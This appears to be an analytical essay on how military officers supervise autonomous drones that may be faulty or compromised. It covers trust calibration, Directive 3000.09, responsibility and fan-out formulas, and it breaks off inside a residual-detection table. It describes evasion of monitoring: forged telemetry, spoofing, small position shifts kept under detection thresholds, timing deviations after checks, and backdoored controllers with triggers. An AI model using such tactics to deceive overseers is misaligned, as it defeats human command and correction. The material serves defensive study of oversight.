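# Commanding autonomous aircraft whose internal state cannot be verified

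## What an officer can and cannot know about an autonomous aircraft

Manned-unmanned teaming is the military use of crewed and uncrewed vehicles together on one mission. A human officer, the commander, assigns tasks to the uncrewed aircraft from a ship, a crewed aircraft or a ground station, and is responsible for the result. The commander receives reports from each autonomous aircraft under their command, called a unit, and can watch some of what it does, but cannot directly observe its internal state, which consists of its software, sensor readings, memory and goals, and the computations by which its controller turns these into movement.

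Suppose an officer aboard a carrier ship or a large carrier aircraft commands four drones that patrol the sea ahead. Every second, each drone sends telemetry (data on its own position, health and status), and the officer's map shows four symbols moving along four patrol lines. Then drone 3 starts reporting the wrong position. Its symbol stays on its patrol line while the aircraft is eight kilometres to the north and moving away. Its fuel, engine temperature and signal strength all look normal, and nothing on the map distinguishes it from the other three drones.

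In *Manned-Unmanned Teaming (MUM-T)*, Samsó Pericón (2024) asks whether a pilot could recognise misbehaviour in a hacked AI companion, but offers no test of this. She also lists the five levels of control over an uncrewed aircraft in the NATO standard STANAG 4586, which range from receiving the aircraft's data indirectly to full control, including launch and recovery. The officer in the example has level four, which covers control and monitoring in flight, while a deck crew launches and recovers the drones.

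### Directing aircraft without steering them

An officer cannot fly four aircraft by hand at once, so the officer sets goals and steps in at times while software aboard each drone does the moment-to-moment flying. Engineers call this supervisory control. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air-defence command, traces the idea to Thomas Sheridan's work on space flight. Signals to a spacecraft take minutes or hours to arrive, so a controller on the ground cannot steer it in real time, and Sheridan proposed moving part of the control on board. The person then works through two computers, one that displays information and takes orders and another that directs the vehicle. The person plans, instructs the computer, monitors, intervenes and learns from the outcome.

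Much of the officer's work depends on monitoring. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* observes that an operator has to estimate the state of the system before deciding whether to intervene. The officer estimates drone 3's state from drone 3's own telemetry.

Supervisory control leaves open how much the drones may do without asking. Sheridan described ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the operator. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this scale hides a difference in kind between levels five and six. At level five, the computer carries out a suggestion only if the human approves, so the human acts as a gate. At level six, the computer acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, a role Baum and Laux liken to a switch. They add a further form, anticipatory oversight, in which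 a person sets limits before the system operates and revises them based on what it did.

An officer can hold all these positions with a single drone. The officer might approve every weapon release, watch the route and be able to override it, and set the area the drone must stay within before it takes off.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, an old military practice in which the commander states an intent (the purpose, method and end state of the operation) and a tolerable level of risk, and human subordinates make the local decisions. The paper argues that as machines become more autonomous, the human role should move from control towards command, because close control assumes a machine that can do little alone. This argument has merit for a sound unit, but if an adversary may have altered the unit, delegating more also gives the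 commander fewer chances to notice.

Each arrangement also depends on components that an adversary may control. An approval requirement works only if the drone's software waits for approval. A veto works only if the officer notices in time, the order arrives and the drone carries it out. Limits on the patrol area are usually built into the same software as everything else. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) argues for a separate guard at the actuators (the motors and control surfaces), which could still reject an unsafe command when the coordination software can no longer be trusted. On this view, checks on a unit's identity and behaviour complement such a guard but do not replace it.

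### Situation awareness and calibrated trust

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts the standard definition of situation awareness, from the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. In the example, the officer perceives a symbol on the eastern patrol line, concludes that the eastern sector is under watch, and projects that drone 3 will be back over the deck in forty minutes. All three are false, although the officer reasoned correctly, because the second and third were based on the false position perceived at the first level.

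The National Academies committee distinguishes obvious attacks on information, such as shutting down a sensor, from subtle ones on the integrity of incoming data. An officer knows that something is missing after an obvious attack, but nothing appears to be missing after a subtle one. The committee lists methods for detecting subtle attacks among the research gaps.

The supervisor's job makes this worse. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) notes that people find it hard to stay vigilant through long passive monitoring, and that an emergency then brings a sudden spike of work. It also warns that switching between the whole situation and a single vehicle can reduce awareness of both. For example, an officer who suspects drone 3 and studies it closely may lose track of drones 1, 2 and 4.

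What the officer does with an incomplete picture depends partly on trust. Lee and See, whose review *Trust in automation* (2004) supplies much of the field's vocabulary, define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can actually do, and it can miss in two directions:

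- Over-trust exceeds the machine's capability and leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene while a malfunctioning navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In the example, an over-trusting officer sends the carrier through water that drone 3 never searched.
- Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the capability and leads to disuse. Their example is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. An under-trusting officer recalls all four drones after one odd reading and leaves the ship without a patrol.

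Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trusting one function of a machine and not another, and temporal specificity for trust that follows changes from moment to moment. The officer would do best to trust drone 3's fuel gauge but doubt its reported position, and to doubt the position only from the minute it went wrong. A record of five hundred faultless hours is good evidence that the drone's parts are reliable, but it does not show whether an adversary interfered with the drone this morning.

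### Questioning a person and querying a machine

Commanders have always depended on subordinates whose minds they could not inspect. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the agent does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why). An officer learns about all three in a human subordinate over years, by watching the work, asking for reasons and finding out what the person cares about. The officer can also consider the subordinate's reputation among people who have served with them. Hepworth and colleagues describe mutual trust in Australian doctrine as shared confidence that depends on competence at the task in hand.

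If a human pilot were flying in place of drone 3, the officer could ask over the radio what coastline is under the left wing, and could hear hesitation in the answer. The pilot could also notice that the view doesn't match the instruments and report it without being asked. People do lie and defect, and armed forces vet them for that reason, but a lying pilot has to deceive colleagues and a commander who knows the pilot's habits and voice.

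When the officer queries drone 3, the reply comes from the software and sensors that are in doubt. A second query returns the same position with the same confidence. Lee and See name two further differences between trusting a machine and trusting a human subordinate. Automation has no intentions of its own but embodies its designers' intentions, so an adversary who alters it has replaced the purpose on which trust rested. A human subordinate is also aware of the commander's opinion and has reason to deserve it, whereas trust between a person and a machine has no such symmetry.

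Designers often propose that autonomous systems explain their decisions. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich want these systems to display their reasons together with measures of confidence, and Samsó Pericón holds that watching the platforms is not enough unless the stages of the decision are also visible. Such displays should help an officer notice when an uncompromised drone is following a poor plan. They help much less against an adversary, because altered software can also generate the explanation. Even with sound software, a drone that receives strong, consistent but false navigation signals may report high confidence in the wrong position.

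### Five ways a unit goes wrong

A unit is faulty if it has broken down, and compromised if an adversary has altered its inputs, software, controller or command link. The officer sees both kinds of unit through the same screen, and the table shows what might appear there for drone 3 in each case.

| What goes wrong | Telemetry on the officer's screen | What the drone does | What could give it away |
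|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary fault:** a part breaks or a program contains a bug | Often an error flag, a gap or figures that conflict; sometimes nothing unusual | Flies badly or loses one function | The trouble fits a known failure of that part |
| **False sensor input:** an adversary feeds the sensors, for instance by GPS spoofing (sending false satellite-navigation signals) | Good health and a false position, which sound software has computed from false signals | Leaves its patrol line while steering to stay on it | Radar or a view of the coast disagrees with the reported position |
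| **Hijacked command link:** an adversary sends orders that the drone accepts as the commander's | Good health and a course that nobody on the ship ordered; an ordinary patrol if the adversary forges the reports as well | Carries out the adversary's orders competently | The officer's own orders have no effect |
| **Altered software:** an adversary has changed the program on board | Whatever the adversary chose, a normal patrol included | Anything the airframe allows, at a time of the adversary's choosing | An outside check of the software, or an outside view that contradicts the reports |
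| **Backdoored controller:** a trained controller contains a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off | Possibly true and ordinary reports throughout | Flies normally until the trigger appears, then acts wrongly | The wrong act itself; before it, perhaps nothing |

A drone eight kilometres from its line fits several rows of the table. It may have a broken sensor, a spoofed receiver, a hijacked link or altered code, and the right response depends on which. If the receiver is spoofed, the officer can order drone 3 to disregard satellite navigation and fly home on a compass heading, because the software that executes the order is sound. A drone with a hijacked link may never act on that order, and one with altered software may acknowledge it but stay on its course. The other three drones probably carry the same trained controller as drone 3, so they would share any backdoor in it,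 and comparing the drones before the trigger appears would show no difference.

### When the officer's own display is false

An adversary may attack the computer between the officer and the drones instead of a drone itself. Under supervisory control, as Hawley and colleagues explain, the officer sees and acts only through that computer. The map could then show drone 3 heading for the ship when all four drones are where they should be, and the officer might order the destruction of a sound aircraft. The adversary could also make the map look normal when all four drones are in trouble, or alter orders between the officer's keyboard and the transmitter.

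Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement independently and then combine it with the machine's output from people who think through the machine, so that their beliefs depend on its representations. An officer in a windowless control room belongs to the second group. Even if no weapon is released without the officer's approval, that approval may provide no independent check, because it rests on a picture created by the adversary.

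Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich favour a central command node with a backup that takes over if it fails, partly because this makes authority clear and human oversight easier. The backup protects less well against falsification than against the loss of a node, because if it runs the same software on the same data feed, it will display the same false map.

### The independent channel

The officer therefore needs at least one independent channel, meaning a source of information about drone 3 that an attacker who controls its telemetry does not also control. Examples include the ship's radar, a lookout with binoculars, the camera of drone 2, and the measured round-trip time of a radio signal to drone 3, provided that the drone cannot falsify its own reply time. If the display itself is in doubt, the channel also has to reach the officer by another route, such as a voice call from the radar operator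 on an escort ship.

Whether two sensors are independent depends on the attack. Drone 2's camera is independent of drone 3's satellite receiver, but if an adversary has altered the whole fleet's software, both may give false readings. Four drones receiving the same spoofed signals can all report wrong positions without any one report standing out from the others.

Radar accuracy also limits what an officer can know. If the radar places a drone to within 200 metres, a 100-metre shift by an adversary stays within the measurement error. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) addresses an adversary who knows of the monitoring and keeps the position error small. The paper's monitor combines evidence about the integrity of position data with evidence about whether a unit's part in the shared work is consistent with cooperation. In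 *DASH* (2025), a command centre also looks beyond reported position by verifying the outcomes of tasks and comparing ground vehicles with one another.

When radar and telemetry disagree, the officer knows that one of them is wrong but still has to decide which. That requires a third source or knowledge of how each one fails, as well as a willingness to act on the contradiction. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available, and an officer with that habit gains little from a second source.

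### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method settles whether an officer would find out about drone 3. Written rules establish who is responsible and what a design must permit, such as a means of switching a unit off, but they are poor evidence that a tired officer can do what the armed force requires. Theory derives limits from stated assumptions. If a proof shows that some attack leaves no trace in the telemetry, no monitor that relies on telemetry alone will find it. The proof does not show how often an adversary could mount the attack.

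Experiments with people come closest to the officer's task. Researchers can give one group an independent channel, withhold it from another, and attribute the difference in detection to the channel. But the conditions are less realistic. Participants may be students at a desktop simulator, nobody dies if they are wrong, and they face an attack in every session, far more often than they would in service. Flight tests include weather, radio interference and real aircraft, but they are expensive, so there are few runs, usually with prepared crews. A successful test shows that a method can work, but not how often it does.

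Incidents involve real stakes, which experiments lack, but investigators must reconstruct them from partial records with no comparison group, and a compromise that nobody noticed never becomes an incident report. In simulations and robot trials, researchers plant the attack themselves, so they know the truth. They can run the attack thousands of times and count both missed attacks and false alarms, but the attacker behaves only as they programmed it to. Security tests of software and trained controllers show whether a given attack defeats a given check. A successful attack disproves a claim of safety, but a failed one shows only that those testers did not get through with that method in the time they had.

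## Written rules on command and responsibility

The main US rule on armed autonomous aircraft is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds every military department, so it covers an armed drone on a Navy carrier as well as one at an Air Force base. It does not cover unarmed aircraft. If a ship sends drones ahead with only cameras and radar, the directive places no duties on their designers or on the officer commanding them, even though the ship may choose its course based on what the drones report.

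The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the department for keeping this ambiguity when it revised the original 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association also notes the omission. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, points out that the phrase is central to the US position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been a significant step.

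The phrase does not oblige a person to approve each shot. Instead, the directive sorts weapons by who chooses the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a type of ship does not.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.
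- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Who must approve a weapon depends on its category. Most autonomous weapons need the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not, and neither do some supervised autonomous weapons, such as those that defend a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack. Just Security, a legal publication, warns that people routinely confuse these categories. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

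Testers must try the hardware and software in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, run repeated cyber tests and analyse unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) said that such measures would "ensure" that a weapon works as anticipated, while the 2023 version refers only to "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is closer to what tests can establish, but a test supports confidence only in the software that the testers examined. The directive provides for monitoring after fielding to catch changes that call for new tests, but an adversary could alter drone 3 at sea without the test office knowing.

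A revision is due. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 update as the latest. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue a new version, with yearly reviews afterwards. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. Just Security called the update pending in late July. It is unclear whether the department has issued it since, so the 2023 text remains the latest confirmed version.

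The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct, and for safeguards against any company or adversary modifying a system without the government's knowledge. Its clause on commanders' accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy rather than the use of weapons.

### Tampering, lost links and deactivation

The Department of Defense directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that could follow if an outsider interfered with the weapon. It also requires AI that can withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. These requirements are meant to make compromise less likely, but the directive offers less help to an officer who faces a compromised unit anyway, partly because it treats faults and attacks alike. Its definition of "failure" covers coding errors and human mistakes as well as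 jamming, spoofing, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain. Grouping these makes sense for a designer, who has to guard against all of them, but the officer has to tell them apart because the right response differs.

The directive also requires an interface that gives transparent feedback on the system's status. It does not require any of this feedback to come through an independent channel, so Drone 3 could satisfy the rule even if its interface clearly displayed a false position.

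The 2012 version explicitly required designers of a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an uncrewed aircraft to make sure that, if the communications link degraded or failed, the weapon would not choose and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule. Much of its effect survives, but readers have to infer it from the definitions. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and a weapon with such a mode generally needs senior approval. Neither version specifies where a drone should fly after losing its link, or forbids it to attack a target the officer selected earlier, even though the officer can no longer call it back.

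The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off, and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate deployed AI systems that show unintended behaviour. Both provisions depend on somebody noticing the behaviour and on the unit carrying out the command, which it may not do if its software has been altered. The directive does not require a separate guard at the actuators like the one *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* proposes.

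### One order from ship to cockpit

Suppose the officer orders drone 3, which is armed, to patrol the eastern sector and look for a hostile boat. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. It does not reserve the officer's task for a particular rank or seat. The Air Force is leaving open where commanders of its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) will sit. These are semi-autonomous jets meant to fly under the direction of crewed fighters. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes commanders who might sit in a fighter, in a tanker or on the ground. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* also describes a future in which airmen in the air and on the ground command networks of uncrewed aircraft.

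If Drone 3 is a semi-autonomous weapon, it is allowed to detect, track and identify a boat, rank it among other possible targets and time the shot, provided that the officer chooses the target. According to Search, a CCA may one day control itself from engine start to the return to base, except for selecting targets and using weapons.

Bloomberg reporters reviewed an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision foresees a change from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. In Baum and Laux's terms, the officer would change from a gate to a switch. This would put an officer with a compromised unit in a worse position, because doing nothing would no longer withhold consent. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical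 decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This is compatible with the revision, since the official described current practice and the revision describes a possible future.

According to Search, traditional uncrewed aircraft follow a fixed set of pre-approved actions when they lose contact, so the crew knows in advance what the aircraft will do. This predictability also helps security. If drone 3 is supposed to climb, circle for ten minutes and fly home on a set heading, a radar operator can check each step without telemetry, and a departure from the plan is evidence that something is wrong. The operator has much less to compare against if the drone improvises. However, an adversary who learns the fixed plan can jam the link and know where the aircraft will go.

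Finally, suppose the link returns and a fighter pilot nearer the boat takes over from the ship. Under the NATO standard described earlier, both the officer and the pilot would need level four. The standard's levels describe what a station can do with the aircraft, but a handover must also settle who is responsible for it. The handover becomes dangerous if each person believes the other is in command, or if an adversary sends a false handover message and takes the aircraft while both assume it is in friendly hands. Pilots who share a cockpit avoid the first problem by saying aloud who has control and hearing the other confirm it. A spoken exchange between ship and fighter, over a radio that does not pass through drone 3, would help with both problems. The officer should also tell the pilot what doubts have arisen about the drone, because the pilot's display will not show them.

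Directive 3000.09 contains no handover procedure, so handover is left to service manuals. Air Combat Command, the Air Force headquarters responsible for fighters, has drafted three volumes of CCA operating manuals. Search has reviewed them but does not describe their rules on handover. The organisation responsible for the manuals may also change, because a Pentagon memorandum of 30 September 2026 set out a path to a separate command for autonomous warfare. That command is still a concept, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

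### A test pilot's case for a manual of surprises

Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA (the YFQ-42A), writes in a personal capacity and compares his new role to a dog handler's. When an ordinary aircraft does something odd, aircrews assume a malfunction and fix it, or fall back on a list of limits in order of priority. This works for software that follows rules, because it should do only what its programmers specified. Search calls the software that flies a CCA an agent, which can find solutions that its operator did not anticipate. Its behaviour can therefore be "both correct and unexpected", and an operator who stops every unexpected action loses the benefit it was bought for. Search thinks a service unwilling to allow such behaviour should buy remote-controlled drones or missiles instead.

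He finds that existing manuals cover how to approve or veto actions but not how to judge whether a surprising agent is clever or broken. He rejects three ways to fill this gap. Orders from senior leaders would dictate what is valuable, which operators should decide themselves. A line in each aircraft's manual telling crews to expect the unexpected would be too vague to use. Amending Directive 3000.09 would put fine technical detail into a document unsuited to it. He instead proposes a single "agent manual" for everyone who supervises such aircraft, whatever the airframe, since CCA variants share a common autonomy core. The Air Force already has manuals of this kind for flight testing and medical evacuation.

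The manual would rate a task by its difficulty for the agent rather than for a person. An agent that has learned close air support inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape. The manual would also replace intuition with probabilities. Simulations would map how reliable the agent is at each task, and operators would compare its training conditions with those of the day's mission, including the quality of the sensor data. Search warns that a bug in the latest update can cause an error no matter how good the training was. The rating would also depend on how often the operator can give commands. A fighter pilot racing to an interception may have time for only one command every five minutes, which makes the same task riskier.

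In one of his examples, a patrol area loses a corner. A human pilot adjusts the route without much thought, but an agent may cut across to cover more ground. With a common manual, operators could diagnose the behaviour once and share the lesson with every fleet.

Search gives the example of a wrong turn on the autonomy core's first live flight in one of these aircraft, in autumn 2025. The software had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a defined area of the map, and work out which way to turn to stay inside it. This would have been easy for a human pilot or an autopilot with fixed rules, but the aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He took over and commanded a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible mid-air collision. A specialist was on call throughout, which he says a combat pilot could not count on.

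The episode supports only part of his argument. It shows that an agent can fail at a task that looks trivial to a person, and that an operator needs to know which tasks those are. But neither this episode nor anything else in the article gives a case from flight in which a surprise turned out to be right. Search treated the turn as an error and overrode it, as he would have under the older habit. He could do so because he had a clear task to judge the turn against, a safe heading ready, and an aircraft that responded to his command. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, sets a different aim. In a paper covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine in *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early in Collaborative Combat*, she argued that developers must get teaming right so that these aircraft do what their human partners need and expect.

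### The security objection and a reply

*Search* does not discuss hijacked aircraft, but a manual that teaches officers to accept surprises could delay the detection of one. If drone 3 left its patrol line and turned north, an officer with the older habit would suspect a fault at once, while one with the new training might wait, supposing that the agent had found a better way to search the sector. An adversary could exploit this by making each deviation look like initiative.

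If sound drones improvise freely, a surprise can become almost worthless as a warning that a drone is compromised, even when the adversary does nothing differently. Suppose, for illustration, that an adversary has compromised the drone on 100 of 100,000 flights, and that it does something surprising on 90 of those 100. If sound drones surprise their officers on 1 per cent of flights, they add 999 surprises, and about 8 per cent of all surprises come from compromised drones. If sound drones improvise freely and surprise their officers on 30 per cent of flights, they add 29,970 surprises, and the share from compromised drones falls to 0.3 per cent.

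In Search's defence, he wants officers to judge surprises on their merits, which is more demanding than tolerating them. His reliability map could also help with security, because a strange turn during a task that the agent nearly always performs well is more suspicious than one in unfamiliar conditions. If the officer treated every surprise as an attack, he or she would keep recalling sound aircraft, and an adversary could empty the patrol line by provoking odd behaviour.

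The best reply goes further than Search and separates freedom of action from honesty of reporting. An agent may need latitude in how it searches a sector, but not in whether it reports its true position, acknowledges and obeys orders, stays inside its area, or leaves target selection to the officer. A manual could call for judgement about how the agent searches and immediate suspicion if it fails to do any of the others. If drone 3 turns north and reports the turn, the officer can ask whether the move serves the task. If it turns north while its telemetry still shows it on the patrol line, a clever search plan cannot explain the mismatch. Suppose that, in the same 100,000 flights, sound drones misreport their position by kilometres on 10 because of a fault, and compromised drones do so on 50. Five out of six such mismatches would then be due to an adversary.

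Directive 3000.09 requires means to deactivate systems that show *unintended* behaviour. This reply also fits that wording, because a move can surprise the officer and still serve the officer's intent.

The separation works only if the officer has an independent channel that reveals the mismatch. It also doesn't stop an adversary who reports the drone's position truthfully, obeys most orders and stays inside the area, but searches it badly enough to miss the hostile boat. The reliability map helps little in that case, because an adversary familiar with the map can choose failures that look typical. Search's point about buggy updates also applies to malicious ones, and the shared autonomy core that lets a correction reach every fleet would spread a malicious change to every fleet too.

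### Answering for a unit that nobody could check

One position is that if drone 3 leads the officer to attack a fishing boat, the officer should bear full responsibility. The Department of Defense directive adopts the principle that personnel remain responsible for the deployment and use of AI. Such a rule keeps at least one person from blaming the software and gives that person a reason to check. But blaming officers for something they could not have detected cannot make them more careful, and it can make them refuse to use the aircraft. On a related point, Search writes that operators will have no reason to take responsibility without guidance on what they answer for.

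Some philosophers hold that such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. The law of command responsibility gives this view some support, because it holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. A drone cannot commit a crime, and the "should have known" test is hard to meet if nobody in the officer's place could have known. But the argument for a gap is stronger for a faulty unit than for a compromised one, because an adversary caused the compromised unit's harm on purpose, even if no court can try that person.

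On another view, responsibility belongs to everyone involved in providing the officer with the drone. The directive already gives many of them duties. Senior officials approve certain weapons, testers assess them, and the services certify that operators are properly trained. Spreading responsibility this way holds people responsible for what they could have prevented, but each of them may blame the next.

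International law, by comparison, starts from the attack rather than the weapon's design. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Law of War Manual sets out a corresponding duty. *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, connects this duty to autonomous wingmen, which could give a pilot extra seconds to understand a situation before striking. By that reasoning, better machines raise the standard of care because they make more verification feasible.

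The word "feasible" is also the fairest basis for assigning blame for drone 3. If the ship's radar contradicted the drone's position and the officer authorised the attack without checking it, the officer failed to take an available precaution. If no radar, camera or second aircraft could see the area, the officer could not have detected the false position, and most of the blame belongs to those who fielded an armed drone with no means of checking it. The officer would still bear some blame, because they knew the target rested on a single unverified source and could have held fire.

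## Theory: how many aircraft one officer can supervise and which attacks leave a trace

Whether an officer could feasibly have checked drone 3 depends on how much time the officer had for each aircraft and whether the attack changed anything a check could detect. An officer supervising too many drones may miss visible evidence, and even unlimited time won't help if the attack leaves the available data unchanged.

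### From neglect time to fan-out

Fan-out is the number of units that one person can supervise effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from how long a robot can do without its operator. Neglect time is how long the robot works acceptably after the operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. Each robot goes through a cycle of neglect and interaction, and occupies the operator for only part of it:

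share of attention = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If one robot takes a seventh of the operator's attention, the operator can look after seven robots. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each drone can patrol for 60 seconds before it needs the officer's attention, and the officer then spends 10 seconds on it. The fan-out, or the number of drones one officer can supervise, is 60/10 + 1 = 7, because the officer can spend 10 seconds on each of six other drones while the first patrols unattended.

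Suppose the officer also spends 15 seconds of every visit checking whether the drone's reports are true, for instance by asking the radar operator for the drone's position and comparing the answer with the map. Interaction time rises to 25 seconds and fan-out falls to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4. The officer's four drones would then need 100 seconds of attention in every 85-second cycle.

The officer could instead check each drone on every third visit. Average interaction time would be 15 seconds and fan-out would be 5, but the interval between checks on the same drone would grow from 85 seconds to 225. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers about 4 kilometres in the shorter interval and 11 in the longer one. The officer should also vary the timing, because an adversary who knew the schedule could keep the drone on course until just after each check.

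Giving the order is usually a small part of the interaction. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as a command. They suspect that understanding each robot's situation limits fan-out the most. Software can choose the robot for the operator, but if it measures need poorly, it may keep sending the operator back to a robot with a broken wheel. An adversary could exploit such software by making drone 1 raise repeated alarms while drone 3 leaves its patrol line.

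### Testing the formula

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a version of the formula on people who directed up to 18 simulated robots through mazes. They replaced neglect time with activity time, which also includes any time the robot keeps working while the operator attends to it:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

The two versions agree if the robot works throughout the interaction. If it stops and waits for instructions, the "+ 1" disappears and the officer in the first calculation can supervise six drones instead of seven. *FleetScape* (2026) still uses the formula to choose fleet sizes for a study in which each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds.

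In mazes with many obstacles, Olsen and Wood measured a fan-out of 1.5 for robots that simply headed for their goal and 5.1 for robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles. With fewer obstacles, the figure for the planning robots rose to 9.1. They could not observe when a person was thinking about a robot, so they calculated interaction time from the formula and checked whether it stayed constant across robots with the same controls. It did in these mazes, but not when a smaller display forced people to scroll. These results are evidence that the formula is roughly consistent, but they don't show that it predicts how many robots a new operator can handle.

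They had first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone in a maze until the robots got stuck. This greatly overestimated how long operators actually left the robots alone, partly because operators saw dead ends coming and partly because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems. An officer who suspected an attack would probably also return sooner. If the officer returned to each drone after 30 seconds instead of 60 and spent 25 seconds on it, fan-out would be only 2.2.

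### Waiting time and unnoticed problems

A drone that needs help does not always get it at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the delay to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the officer is busy with another drone or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell include the time the officer spends thinking about the problem in the interaction time. If checks bring the interaction time to 25 seconds, a further 20-second wait for each drone lowers fan-out from 3.4 to 2.3.

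*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from trials with single robots that ten robots would occupy one operator 8.5 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. These figures are averages, and the paper warns that they put no limit on how many robots might call for help at once or how long they would wait.

Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences, over two half-hour sessions. Problems the operators hadn't noticed caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds caused by queueing for their attention. When the researchers included waiting in the formula for how many aircraft one person can supervise, the predicted number fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision software.

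The 36 per cent fall came with the most automated software, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version showed upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak evidence. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

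Even the upper limit assumes that the officer works without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance worsened significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. The officer's four drones would take up 57 per cent of the time without checks and 80 per cent with a check on every third visit. Observed numbers vary much more than the formula suggests. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, cite a review that puts the maximum for active control at four aircraft. In a US military field study described in *GURU* (2026), one person supervised 100 robots, although the workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold.

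The formula also assumes that the units are alike and work independently. If drone 2 has to cover a gap left by drone 3, one problem creates work on two aircraft. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem, which matters more for security. Neglect time ends when performance drops below an acceptable level, but someone has to see the drop. An adversary who forges drone 3's telemetry can hide the drop, so there is no limit on how long the officer could take to notice.

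### Detection by residual

A computer could take over the 15-second check. It would need a model of how the drone moves, and it would repeat four steps each time a reading arrived:

1. Predict the reading from the drone's estimated position and speed and the commands it received.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual.
3. Sound an alarm if the residual is above a set threshold.
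4. Use the residual to correct the estimate, then wait for the next reading.

If drone 3 is flying east at 50 metres per second, the model predicts that it will be 50 metres further east one second later. If its telemetry shows 53 metres, the residual is 3 metres, which a gust or ordinary sensor noise could explain. If the telemetry shows 90 metres, the residual is 40 metres and something is probably wrong, though it could be a fault rather than an attack.

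The designer has to choose the threshold. Suppose ordinary residuals follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3 metres, each of the four drones sends one reading per second, and the officer needs 25 seconds to investigate an alarm. The table shows what happens at three thresholds, and how often the monitor would miss a single reading that an adversary had shifted by 10 metres.

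| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Officer's time to investigate them | Chance of missing the 10-metre shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 metres | 655 | 4.5 hours | 9% |
| 9 metres | 39 | 16 minutes | 37% |
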